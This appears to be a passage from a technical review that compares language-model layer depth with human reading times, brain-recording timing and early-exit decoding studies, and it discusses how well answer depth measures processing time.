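Gaze duration, measured by eye tracking, is the time from when the eyes first land on a word until they move to another word. If a reader looks at the start of "fishermen" for 210 milliseconds and then at its end for 90, the gaze duration is 300 milliseconds. In self-paced reading, a person presses a button to reveal the next word, and the time between presses is the reading time. In the Maze task, the person sees two words at each step and has to choose the one that can continue the sentence. The N400 is a negative shift in the brain's electrical potential that peaks at about 400 milliseconds, when the eyes have usually already moved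 to another word.

### Surprisal from every layer

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, tested 21 GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with 6 to 64 layers. They count 15 datasets of human responses, although their main results have 17 rows. For every word, they computed surprisal at each layer with the logit lens, and with the tuned lens for the 14 models that had one. They then compared two regressions, in which the response is the average over people:

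Baseline: response = length and frequency of the word and the two before it + surprisal of the two words before it + error

With surprisal: the same terms + b · surprisal of the word + error

The gain is how much the extra term raises the log-likelihood. Kuribayashi and colleagues averaged it across models and within each fifth of the layers.

The clearest comparison uses the Natural Stories corpus, because people read the same ten stories in both self-paced reading and the Maze task. The gains below are in thousandths:

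| Measure and lens | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading, logit lens | 23.59 | 23.75 | 21.16 | 13.37 | 7.11 |
| Self-paced reading, tuned lens | 16.88 | 14.53 | 11.36 | 8.14 | 6.32 |
| Maze, logit lens | 1.63 | 4.26 | 8.22 | 18.19 | 31.81 |
| Maze, tuned lens | 9.70 | 17.56 | 24.15 | 32.86 | 39.63 |

If these are gains per word, as their size suggests, logit-lens surprisal from the first fifth of the layers explains about 4.6 percent of the variation in self-paced reading that the baseline leaves unexplained, and surprisal from the last fifth explains 1.4 percent. For the Maze task, the first fifth explains 0.3 percent and the last fifth 6.2 percent. Both lenses show this reversal, so a fault in one of them is unlikely to be the cause.

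Kuribayashi and colleagues connect this to how much processing each measure captures. In self-paced reading, people often press the button before they have finished with a word, and the remaining effort slows their reading of the next words. The time spent on a word may therefore reflect only an early stage of processing it. In the Maze task, people have to work out whether a word fits before they can choose it.

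They also fitted one regression to the gains from all 15,833 combinations of dataset, model, layer and lens. From the lowest layer to the highest, the gain falls by 12.4 thousandths for gaze duration and 11.5 for self-paced reading, and rises by 4.6 for the N400 and 65.8 for the Maze task. The reported p-values for the differences between gaze duration and both the N400 and the Maze task are below 0.001. These p-values are probably too small, because neighbouring layers and related models give similar gains on the same data and so aren't independent evidence.

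### Texts and languages that break the pattern

Later layers fit even the fast measures best on a set of filler sentences, which experimenters mix in with their test items. With the tuned lens, the gain rises from 8.60 in the first fifth of the layers to 13.33 in the last fifth for self-paced reading, and from 8.94 to 14.00 for gaze duration. Natural Stories also uses self-paced reading, so the best layer must depend on something besides response speed. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that it depends on the complexity of the sentences.

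The N400 results are mixed too. On the UCL corpus, a set of sentences from novels, the logit lens gives the largest gain in the first fifth of the layers (57.45, compared with 32.26 in the last). But the tuned lens gives the largest gain in the last fifth (37.11, compared with 11.31 in the first). With the tuned lens, the last fifth fits best in four of the eight N400 datasets, and the first, middle or fourth fifth fits best in the others.

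Many N400 datasets include only the last word of a sentence, where people may do extra work to put the whole sentence together. Kuribayashi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on words that end a sentence or clause. For the UCL N400 data, the gain was then higher in the last fifth of layers with both lenses. But early layers lost some of their advantage on fast measures. In Natural Stories, the tuned-lens gain for self-paced reading was 0.24 in the first fifth and 0.53 in the last. In the regression over all datasets, the gain for self-paced reading rose slightly with depth instead of falling.

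The pattern mostly disappears in a test on 13 languages, which used gaze durations, multilingual models and the logit lens. Gaze duration is expected to match early layers, but the fourth or last fifth of the layers fit best in 11 of the languages. The first fifth fit best only in Hebrew and Russian. Kuribayashi and colleagues cite reports that multilingual models process other languages through English in their middle layers, which could weaken the match in those layers. This doesn't explain why the fourth fifth also fit best in English (23.53, compared with 4.51 for the first).

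### Why inner layers can fit reading better than the last layer

Kuribayashi and colleagues set out to explain why earlier studies had found that surprisal from larger language models predicts reading times worse than surprisal from smaller ones, even though larger models predict text better. Those studies used only the last layer. When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer instead, larger models generally predicted human responses at least as well as smaller ones, but they still did worse on the Maze times in Natural Stories.

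Picking the best layer after seeing the results favours models with many layers, because they have more chances to fit well. *The Depth of a Prediction* also points out that the study chose the layer and measured its fit on the same data. But luck with a single layer is unlikely to explain the result, because in models with at least a billion parameters, typically about 80 percent of the inner layers fit reading data better than the best last layer in the same model family.

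A likely reason is that the last layer of a large model predicts rare words too well. Such a model is trained on far more text than any person has read and can use every earlier word in the passage. Suppose a story has mentioned fishermen and a storm, and continues, "They spent the morning repairing their broken nets." The model may give "nets" a high probability, while a reader who has partly forgotten the beginning slows down on it. An inner layer that has used less of the context gives "nets" a higher surprisal, which better matches the reader's slowdown. In the gaze data from the Dundee corpus, switching from the last layer to the best inner layer reduced errors most on long, infrequent words.

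Kuribayashi and colleagues tested directly how much context each layer uses by comparing its tuned-lens surprisal with that of a bigram model, which predicts a word from only the word before it. With depth, the surprisals steadily became less like the bigram model's (r = −0.92) and more like those from the output of the best large model (r = 0.95). Predictions taken from early layers are therefore somewhat like those of a model that uses very little context.

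### Layers and the timing of brain activity

Brain recordings track the response to a word from moment to moment, so they can be compared more directly with the order of the layers. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes surgically placed on the brains of nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers also ran a transcript of the podcast through GPT-2 XL.

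For each layer, the researchers reduced the vectors for the words to 50 numbers each. They fitted a linear regression that predicted an electrode's signal from these numbers, and tested it on words left out of the fitting. They repeated this every 25 milliseconds, from two seconds before each word began to two seconds after, using the average signal over a 200-millisecond window. Each layer then had a peak, the moment at which it predicted the signal best. Finally, they correlated the layer numbers, 1 to 48, with the times of the peaks:

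| Brain region | Electrodes | Words the model predicted | Words the model didn't predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the early auditory cortex | 28 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

Predicted words were GPT-2 XL's top guess, and unpredicted words were outside its top five. For predicted words in the temporal pole, layer 1's match to brain activity peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word began, and layer 48's peaked about 400 milliseconds after it began. Earlier layers did not, however, peak earlier near the auditory cortex, and in the anterior superior temporal gyrus they did so only for predicted words.

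The peak before the word begins suggests that the layers could peak in order simply because they describe different words. Goldstein and colleagues took each vector from the position of the previous word so that the model would know no more than the listener. At that position, low layers mostly represent the previous word, and high layers predict the current one. The brain responds to the previous word first, which could make the low layers peak earlier.

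Goldstein and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by blending the vectors of the first and last layers in varying proportions to make 10,000 sets of artificial layers. The real layers followed the brain's timing more closely than the artificial ones did, so a straight-line blend can't account for the full result. The real layers could still differ mainly in how much they represent each word, if the change from one word to the next isn't a straight line.

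Two other checks support the finding. The middle layers predict brain activity best, so early and late layers might have predicted it only because they resemble layer 22, the best predictor for the inferior frontal gyrus. When the researchers removed the part of each vector that pointed in the same direction as the best layer's vector, the layers still peaked in the same order. They also replaced the layers with four traditional levels of linguistic description (sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning), and these did not peak in order.

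Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, studied only three listeners but used 10 hours of audiobooks for each, about 270,000 words. They recorded brain activity with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Their regressions ran in the opposite direction, predicting the model's vectors from brain activity at each moment from 2.5 seconds before a word to 3 seconds after. They chose nine layers from each model, spaced from 10 to 90 percent of its depth. They defined each layer's time as the middle of the period in which its prediction score was at least 95 percent of its maximum.

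The correlation between depth and time averaged 0.99 across the nine models in the main analysis. (Raugel and colleagues report a total of 17 models in the conference abstract and 22 in the full text.) A correlation this high shows that the layers peak in a very regular order, but not that the delays are large, since nine layers that peaked exactly one millisecond apart would have a correlation of 1.

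Raugel and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the order disappears:

| Condition | Correlation between depth and time |
|---|---|
| Smallest Pythia model, 14 million parameters | 0.44 (not significant) |
| Largest Pythia model, 12 billion parameters | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.2 3B without context | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.2 3B with 1,000 words of context | 0.93 |
| Llama-3 8B, most predictable quarter of words | 0.92 |
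| Llama-3 8B, least predictable quarter of words | 0.83 |

Untrained models did not show the order in which deeper layers match later brain activity, so stacking layers isn't enough to produce it. Two models that aren't ordinary transformers did show it. The order differed little between predictable and unpredictable words, which suggests that successful prediction isn't the main cause. Context has the largest effect. Without it, the deeper layers have only the word itself to process, and they no longer match later brain activity.

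### A match of content or of timing

Early layers could match fast human responses even if processing in the model and in people doesn't unfold similarly over time. Suppose gaze duration depends only on a word's length, its frequency and how well it follows the previous word. Early layers would then predict gaze duration well because they contain mostly that information. A lookup table of word pairs would also predict it well, although it has no layers and no order of processing. If the Maze task draws on the whole sentence, late layers will predict Maze responses better than early layers do, again because of the information they contain.

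The Natural Stories result fits this explanation, because the Maze task differs from self-paced reading in more than speed. It requires people to use the context to choose between two words, and Kuribayashi and colleagues cite research showing that it makes greater demands on working memory. Their baseline includes word length and frequency but not bigram surprisal, so we can't tell from their results whether early layers would predict self-paced reading any better than bigram surprisal does.

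To separate content from timing, one can compare responses at different times to the same sentences. Kuribayashi and colleagues tested six brain responses on the UCL corpus, each measured in a fixed window after the word appears. These are the tuned-lens gains:

| Brain response | Window | First fifth of layers | Last fifth of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELAN | 125–175 ms | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| LAN | 300–400 ms | 19.94 | 8.76 |
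| N400 | 300–500 ms | 11.31 | 37.11 |
| EPNP | 400–600 ms | 29.31 | 4.45 |
| P600 | 500–700 ms | 17.70 | 11.36 |
| PNP | 600–700 ms | 25.38 | 1.61 |

If later layers matched later responses, the last fifth of layers should have its advantage at the bottom of the table. Apart from the ELAN, for which no layer helps much, the last fifth has the advantage only for the N400. The first fifth does better for the LAN, even though the LAN falls entirely within the N400's window. The first fifth also does better for total reading time, which is slower than gaze duration because it includes any later returns to a word. Kuribayashi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm the link between speed and depth for this wider set of measures. They say it holds mainly for gaze duration, self-paced reading, the N400 and the Maze task.

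Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for Reading Times*, predicted reading times from whole vectors instead of surprisal. In English, vectors from early layers predicted gaze duration and how long the eyes first rest on a word better than surprisal did, but surprisal was often as good or better for total reading time. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, surprisal and other single-number predictors were often as good as the vectors or better. They see the English result as an alignment between depth and the stages of reading, but attribute it to early layers representing words and local structure. They took each vector from the position of the word being read, so an early vector is close to a description of that word. A regression can obtain the word's length or frequency from it without using the order of the layers.

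A vector also gives the regression far more predictors than surprisal does. *The Depth of a Prediction* cites a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues in which vectors from untrained networks achieved much of the fit of trained vectors of the same size. Random weights can still give different words different vectors, so this part of the fit doesn't require the network to process words in human-like stages.

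Results for difficult sentences are harder to interpret. Both *The Depth of a Prediction* and *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describe a newer finding that shallow layers fit ordinary reading better, but deeper layers fit better where the syntax is hard. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", for example, readers first take the deer to be what the man hunted, and they slow down at "ran". Deeper layers may match this slowdown because people need more processing time there, or because only the deeper layers contain the grammatical information that causes the difficulty.

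*The Depth of a Prediction* comes closer to testing whether the order of the layers matters. Its baseline includes bigram surprisal and surprisal from the best single layer. The researchers shuffled the layers and recalculated their timing measure, the average layer at which a word's surprisal changes. Shuffling changes only the order of the surprisal values. The real order predicted reading times better than the shuffled one in seven of eight corpora, by an average of 0.23 thousandths of a nat per word (p = 0.016).

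This is evidence that the order of the layers carries some, but very little, information about reading time. It comes from comparing different words, so it doesn't show that early layers correspond to early stages of reading. Words with a late change may also be ones whose probability depends on distant context, and people may read them slowly for that reason alone.

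## What does depth measure if every token gets the same computation?

A 32-layer transformer runs all 32 layers on every token. If its answer to one question settles at layer 15 and its answer to another at layer 30, the two answers still take the same time to output.

*One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that a 28-layer model with 7 billion parameters produced 7.5 tokens per second on a laptop, or one every 133 milliseconds. Converting the final vector into scores takes about as long as 2.4 layers, so each layer takes roughly 4.4 milliseconds. An answer that settles at layer 7 could be read after about 31 milliseconds and one that settles at layer 21 after about 92, but the model would output either one only after 133.

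An observer can calculate the 31 and 92 milliseconds only after all the layers have run, because the guess at layer 15 could still change in the 17 layers that follow. Measuring a person's reaction time doesn't require this hindsight, because the person stops and responds.

One reply is that a model whose answer settles at layer 15 could have stopped there. This can be tested, because early-exit systems do stop partway. If stopping where the answer settles saves time without making the output worse, then answer depth does at least measure the time the model would have needed.

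### Stopping at a confident prediction

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, gave a transformer a rule for stopping. After each layer, the system computes a confidence score c between 0 and 1, and it stops at the first layer where the score reaches a threshold λ:

exit layer = min{ ℓ : c(ℓ) ≥ λ }, or the last layer if no score reaches λ

"Confident Adaptive Language Modeling" tests three scores. The first is the gap between the two highest probabilities. The second is the cosine similarity between a layer's vector and the previous layer's, which is high when the vector has almost stopped changing direction. The third comes from a small classifier trained to predict whether the current guess matches the final one.

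Here is a made-up example with eight layers, using the probability of the top guess as the confidence score:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top guess | the | city | Chicago | Chicago | Chicago | Springfield | Springfield | Springfield |
| Probability | 10% | 15% | 35% | 60% | 45% | 55% | 75% | 90% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model stops at layer 4 and outputs "Chicago". With 0.7, it stops at layer 7 and outputs "Springfield", and with 0.95 it runs all eight layers. The prediction depth is 6 regardless of the threshold. The exit layer determines how long the model actually runs, but it can be earlier or later than the layer where the answer settles, because the stopping rule can use only the layers already run.

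Schuster and colleagues also tested an oracle, a rule that stops as soon as the guess matches the model's final top prediction. They used T5, a model with one stack of layers for reading a text and another, with eight layers, for writing. When T5 summarised news articles, the oracle used an average of 1.53 of the eight writing layers per token. The summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, compared with 38.32 for the full model, so skipping the layers after the first match barely changed the score. The oracle can't save time in practice, though, because getting the final prediction requires running every layer.

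The gap between the top two probabilities was the best of the usable scores. When Schuster and colleagues allowed an average quality loss of up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model used 1.73 layers per token and ran an estimated 3.5 times as fast. With a limit of 0.02, it used 3.75 layers and ran about twice as fast.

These savings are in time, not computation. Checking the probabilities after every layer requires multiplying by the whole unembedding matrix each time, and at both limits the writing stack did about twice as many arithmetic operations per token as the full model. It could still be faster because the next layer can start while the check is running.

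Every layer of this T5 model had also been trained to predict the next token, with the loss weighted from 1/36 for the first layer to 8/36 for the last. Ordinary training scores only the last layer's prediction. The early matches may therefore come partly from this training, and they don't show how soon an ordinary language model could stop.

### Right answers that later layers replace

Stopping early can improve an answer as well as speed it up. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) also criticized conventional networks for using the same amount of computation on easy and hard inputs. They attached six extra classifiers to image networks, at points from 15 to 90 percent of the way through the computation. For up to about 95 percent of images, at least one of these classifiers gave the right class before the end. They call the computation after that point "overthinking".

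In up to about half of a network's errors, at least one earlier classifier had chosen the right class. With six earlier classifiers, this is easier than it sounds. Six independent random guesses would include the right class 47 percent of the time with ten classes, as in the simplest image set tested, but only 3 percent of the time with 200 classes, as in the hardest.

Early exits recovered some of these answers and raised accuracy by up to 8 percent. But when the classifiers disagree, a correct one tends to have low confidence, so the image continues to the later layers. Kaya and colleagues therefore found this kind of overthinking harder to prevent than the kind that only wastes computation.

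### The states that later tokens need

When a language model stops early on one token, it doesn't compute vectors that the next token may need. At each layer, attention uses stored vectors, called keys and values, that the same layer computed for earlier tokens. Suppose a 32-layer model stops at layer 15 for "Springfield" and runs all 32 layers for the next word. At layer 20, attention has no keys or values for "Springfield".

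The T5 system copies the exit layer's vector to the layers above, and each skipped layer computes its own keys and values from it. This worked well in the oracle test. When Schuster and colleagues copied the exit layer's keys and values instead, the ROUGE-L score fell to 23.02. Apparently, the upper layers can use an early vector, but only if they apply their own weights to it.

*River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) compares this with three other repairs. The system can run the missing layers when a later token needs them, but this loses most of the savings in a long text. It can require each token to stop no later than the token before it, so that nothing looks up a missing vector, but this leaves few layers for a hard word late in a sentence. Or it can hide the token from the upper layers, which makes the text worse.

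Another proposed solution uses "exit" more loosely. After a few ordinary layers, a token switches to compressed copies of all the remaining layers, with 4-bit weights. These copies produce the missing keys and values. On grade-school mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 1B switched after an average of 3.79 of its 16 layers and ran 2.16 times as fast, but its accuracy fell from 33.2 to 29.3 percent.

The layer where a token switches to compressed layers is a poor indicator of when its answer settles. The system switches when a layer barely changes the direction of the token's vector, because the size of that change predicts how much error the compressed layers will introduce. The token then passes through compressed copies of all the remaining layers. Compressing every layer from the start was slightly faster (2.31 times) but less accurate (25.1 percent), so most of the speedup comes from faster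 arithmetic.

### What current models save

Kaplan's system comes closer to actually stopping. It has a single exit, halfway up, where a fitted matrix and constant translate the vector as in the tuned lens. If the most likely token has a probability above the threshold, the system outputs it and skips the remaining layers, except to fill in the missing keys and values. In the 28-layer model, a token's processing time is therefore either 14 or 28 layers.

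With a threshold of 0.85, between 24 and 60 percent of tokens stopped at layer 14 of 28, depending on the kind of text. If 60 percent stop there, the average is 19.6 layers, and the model would run 1.43 times as fast if checking whether to stop took no time. Kaplan estimates 1.38 times as fast with the check included, and a test on a laptop gave 1.35.

The text with the highest share of early stops was arithmetic word problems. Kaplan gave three models 60 new problems of this kind:

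| Model | All layers | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 correct | 11 correct | 10 correct |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 correct | 34 correct | 12 correct |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 correct | 40 correct | 28 correct |

In the 7-billion-parameter model at a threshold of 0.7, 87.4 percent of early guesses were acceptable, the highest rate for any kind of text. A guess counted as acceptable if it was among the full model's most probable tokens, those that together make up 90 percent of the probability. But a solution can have mostly correct tokens and still give the wrong answer. It has about 200 tokens, and perhaps five of them carry the answer, so if only those five were wrong, 97.5 percent of the tokens would still be correct.

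One problem asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons. The full model answered 15 miles per gallon, whereas the early-exit version began with a plausible explanation and then gave the distance as 1,000 miles. An error like this may come from early exits at previous tokens rather than at the number itself, because the model continues from the text it has already produced. When Kaplan generated every token from the middle layer of a 24-layer model, the text typically became incoherent after about eight tokens.

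Questions with one-token answers avoid this accumulation of errors. *SimExit*, the exit method in *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025), stops the computation when the entropy of a middle-layer prediction is low enough. The tests used two older 7-billion-parameter models and three sets of questions.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) report a less optimistic result in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*. They tested six models with a rule that stops the model when a middle layer's scores are similar enough to the final ones. A real system couldn't use this rule, because it doesn't have the final scores while it is still running. The researchers looked for the setting that skipped the most layers without lowering accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.

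| Study | Saving | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, 7-billion-parameter model, threshold 0.85 | 1.13 to 1.38 times as fast (estimated) | 26 of 60 arithmetic answers lost |
| Shen and Zou, four models | 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast | 0.2 to 3.9 points |
| *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* | 1.15 times as fast at its best accuracy, 1.40 with some loss | Up to 1 point for the faster setting |
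| Wei and colleagues, six models | 0 to 7.3 percent of layers skipped | Up to 5 points |

Early exit skipped 0.18 percent of Llama 3 8B's layers on general-knowledge questions, or about one layer for every 17 tokens. Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models offer less room for early exit. However, GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newer models, skipped the most layers. The study also found that during Pythia-12B's training, predictions from the middle layers became less like the final layer's.

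Wei and colleagues describe their result as an upper bound, but it applies only to models without extra training whose middle layers are read with the logit lens. In a small Qwen model, Kaplan found that this lens gave an acceptable token from the middle layer at most 1.4 percent of the time, compared with 61 to 78 percent for a fitted matrix. A low saving can therefore mean that the answer isn't in the middle layers yet, or that the lens can't decode it.

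Their rule also requires similar scores over the whole vocabulary. If "Springfield" is the top guess from layer 15 but the scores of thousands of other words keep changing, the model won't stop at layer 15. Shen and Zou estimate a possible speedup of 3.3 times for Llama 3.2 1B, with a 6 percent drop in accuracy, using trained exit layers and counting from the first layer with the right top guess. That estimate assumes that checking and repairing take no time.

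The reply from early exit is therefore only partly right. Models can stop early on many words, but nobody can convert a measured answer depth directly into computation saved. A vector that has almost stopped changing also doesn't show that the answer has settled. Kaplan tested whether the similarity between neighbouring layers, which takes little compute to measure, could predict whether the early guess was acceptable. The rank correlation was between −0.12 and 0.11.

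### Are the layers after the answer idle?

If the answer settles at layer 15, the other 17 layers may seem to have nothing left to do. Csordás and colleagues tested what later layers contribute in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They ran the model normally, ran it again without one of its layers, and measured how much the output of each layer above the gap changed:

change = ‖ output with the gap − normal output ‖ / ‖ normal output ‖

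A value of 0 means the higher layer adds exactly what it added before, and a value of 1 means the difference is as large as the layer's normal output.

Removing a layer from the second half of the model affected the layers above it much less than removing one from the first half did, but it changed the predicted probabilities about as much. The later layers seem to work largely independently of one another, each adjusting the prediction directly.

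To compute the depth score, researchers removed layers only from the processing of earlier tokens. Removing a layer from the second half of the model had almost no effect on the tokens that followed, except for a few layers at the top. The later layers therefore matter mainly for the token the model is about to output. Later tokens need little from the upper layers' processing of earlier ones, which may be why early-exit systems can substitute approximate vectors for the layers they skip.

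Several other measurements change at about the same depth. The size of each layer's addition, relative to the residual stream, drops sharply around the middle and rises again only in the last few layers. The added vectors also switch from pointing against the residual stream to pointing along it, which suggests that layers go from removing information to strengthening what is already there. The logit lens's predictions also begin to approach the model's final prediction around the middle.

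Hu, Zhou and Zhang found the same change of direction in the Qwen2.5 family, 43 to 75 percent of the way through the layers, depending on the model and the test. Qwen 3 32B is partly an exception. According to Csordás and colleagues, its early layers work mostly independently, and the model starts to combine information from earlier tokens only around layer 40 of 64.

The layer-skipping results for Llama come from ten grade-school mathematics problems and are given as the largest effect on any token. A layer that is essential for one number and irrelevant to the other hundred tokens would still look important, so the average effect could be much smaller.

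A layer can also change the probabilities without changing the most likely answer. Suppose a model gives "Springfield" 90 percent and "Chicago" 10 percent, but 60 and 40 percent with one layer removed. "Springfield" is ahead both times, but if the model picks its words at random according to these probabilities, the layer reduces the chance of saying "Chicago" from 40 to 10 percent. Under the usual rules for answer depth, this improvement adds no processing time because the answer had already settled.

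The change halfway up the model also makes layers an uneven unit of time. In an 80-layer model, layers 20 to 30 may build results that later layers use, while layers 60 to 70 are more likely to sharpen a prediction. A regression that treats answer depth as a number gives both ten-layer differences the same weight.

The fraction of the stack may be a better unit than the number of layers for comparing models. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps that predict the vectors of a 48-layer Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 28-layer one. Layers at the same relative height matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. If both models reach an answer at those layers, counting layers would make the larger model look slower, though the two may be at the same stage. This result comes from a single pair of models.

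### Variation, stopping and haste

A person who answers the same question twice rarely takes the same time, and the spread of these times helps researchers distinguish the difficulty of a question from the caution of the person answering. An ordinary transformer computes the same vectors each time it processes the same prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences. Randomness normally enters only after the last layer, when the system picks a token.

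A given model has one answer depth for each question, whereas a group of people would produce a distribution of response times. With people, we can test whether wrong answers to the Illinois question come faster than right ones. We can't make that comparison with a single model, because its top answer to that prompt is either right or wrong. Rewording the prompt would produce some variation, but it changes the input, so it isn't the same as repeating a trial.

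People under time pressure can lower their threshold for responding, trading accuracy for speed. Lowering a model's exit threshold can have a similar effect. When Kaplan lowered the threshold for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.85 to 0.7, the share of tokens that stopped halfway rose from 57 to 69 percent, and the number of correct arithmetic answers fell from 34 to 12. The trade-off was much less regular in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which got 11 problems right at the higher threshold and 10 at the lower one.

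But engineers add the threshold. Studies that compare answer depth with human response times use ordinary forward passes, which have no equivalent of the decision to respond. Telling an ordinary model to answer quickly changes its prompt and may change its answer, but the model still runs every layer for every token.

### Work at other positions

Answer depth is measured at one position in the text. Like the onset layer in Rana's factual questions, it may mark only the layer where an answer reaches that position, after the model computed it several layers earlier at another position.

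A transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so a question that requires work at five positions instead of one doesn't necessarily need more layers. Two questions can therefore have the same answer depth even if the model does far more useful work on one of them. A person who reads a question word by word may also start working on the answer before reaching the end, but that early work takes time that an experimenter can measure.

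The layer-skipping results limit how late such hidden work can happen. In Llama 3.1 70B, the second half of the layers at earlier positions has little effect on later tokens, so an answer first found at layer 60 of an earlier position would probably contribute little at the end of the prompt.

The layer at which the answer settles leaves out even more computation when the model writes out its reasoning first. If a 40-layer model writes 200 tokens of reasoning, it has run 8,000 layers in sequence before it reaches the answer. By then, the text may already contain the answer, so the model only needs to copy it, and the answer could settle at layer 5 even after a long and difficult calculation. Chen and colleagues' example, in which the answer settled earlier when the model repeated it, fits this pattern.

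If reasoning models do better because they write longer texts, as Hu, Zhou and Zhang concluded, the number of written tokens is in some ways a more natural counterpart to response time than depth is. Each token takes time to generate, and the model can write more or fewer of them. But a solution may be long because the model is wordy rather than because the problem is hard.

### Models that can take more steps

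A model that reuses the same layers can in principle run them more often on harder inputs. Csordás and colleagues looked at MoEUT, a mixture-of-experts universal transformer that shares its weights across layers. Such a model can learn an operation once and apply it again at a later step, whereas an ordinary transformer has to learn it separately for each layer.

One experiment compared MoEUT, a transformer that shares layers, with an ordinary transformer of the same size (244 million parameters) after training both on arithmetic. In the four problems inspected, MoEUT used more of its depth, and the amount seemed to vary more with the problem. When trained to predict only the answers, MoEUT got 63 percent right on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, compared with 48 percent for the ordinary model. When both were trained to predict the questions too, MoEUT got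 36 percent and the ordinary model 41 percent, so sharing layers isn't enough on its own to improve accuracy on longer problems.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that can vary how many layers a token passes through. Two layers read the input, a block of four layers then runs repeatedly, and two more layers produce the output. With 32 repetitions, a token passes through 132 layers. The number of repetitions varied randomly during training, so the model learned to work with few or many. It can also stop when another repetition barely changes the prediction.

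With this stopping rule, the number of repetitions measures how long the model actually spends on a token. The model needed fewer repetitions for high-school mathematics than for questions about moral scenarios, so the number doesn't simply follow human ideas of difficulty. Csordás and colleagues question whether such designs will help. If ordinary models use the same depth for easy and hard problems because of how they are trained, repeating layers won't change that, but it might if the cause is the fixed stack of layers.

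Vision researchers have more directly compared the number of steps a network takes with human response times. Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy in biological vision*, used recurrent image networks, whose layers also receive their own earlier output. The network produces a new guess at each step and stops when its confidence reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold makes it slower and more accurate, and with the threshold fixed, it takes more steps on harder images. The number of steps it took predicted how long people took on the same images better than measures from comparable networks without recurrence did.

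*Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models* (Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2023) also uses recurrent networks, but its reaction time metric is the area under the curve of the network's uncertainty at each step, not the step at which the network stops. This metric followed the pattern of human response times in four tasks, including solving mazes and judging whether two dots lie on the same object. It resembles the summed entropy that helped predict human responses from fixed-depth transformers. Summed uncertainty can therefore be the best measure of processing time even in a network that takes a variable number of steps.

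However, letting a model spend more time on some images doesn't guarantee that it will closely match human response times. The recurrent model in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* correlated only weakly with them.

In *Benchmarking the speed-accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks*, Subramanian, Price and colleagues (2025) directly controlled how long people had to respond. They had 148 people sort images into 16 categories and respond close to a beep, which came at a different time in each block of trials. People were more accurate when the beep came later. The researchers compared this improvement with that of networks stopped at different layers, repetitions or exits.

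Cascaded networks matched people best. In these networks, every layer updates at every step with whatever has arrived from below, so the network has a rough answer early and improves it as more information gets through. Recurrent convolutional networks, a popular choice for modelling human vision, matched people worst.
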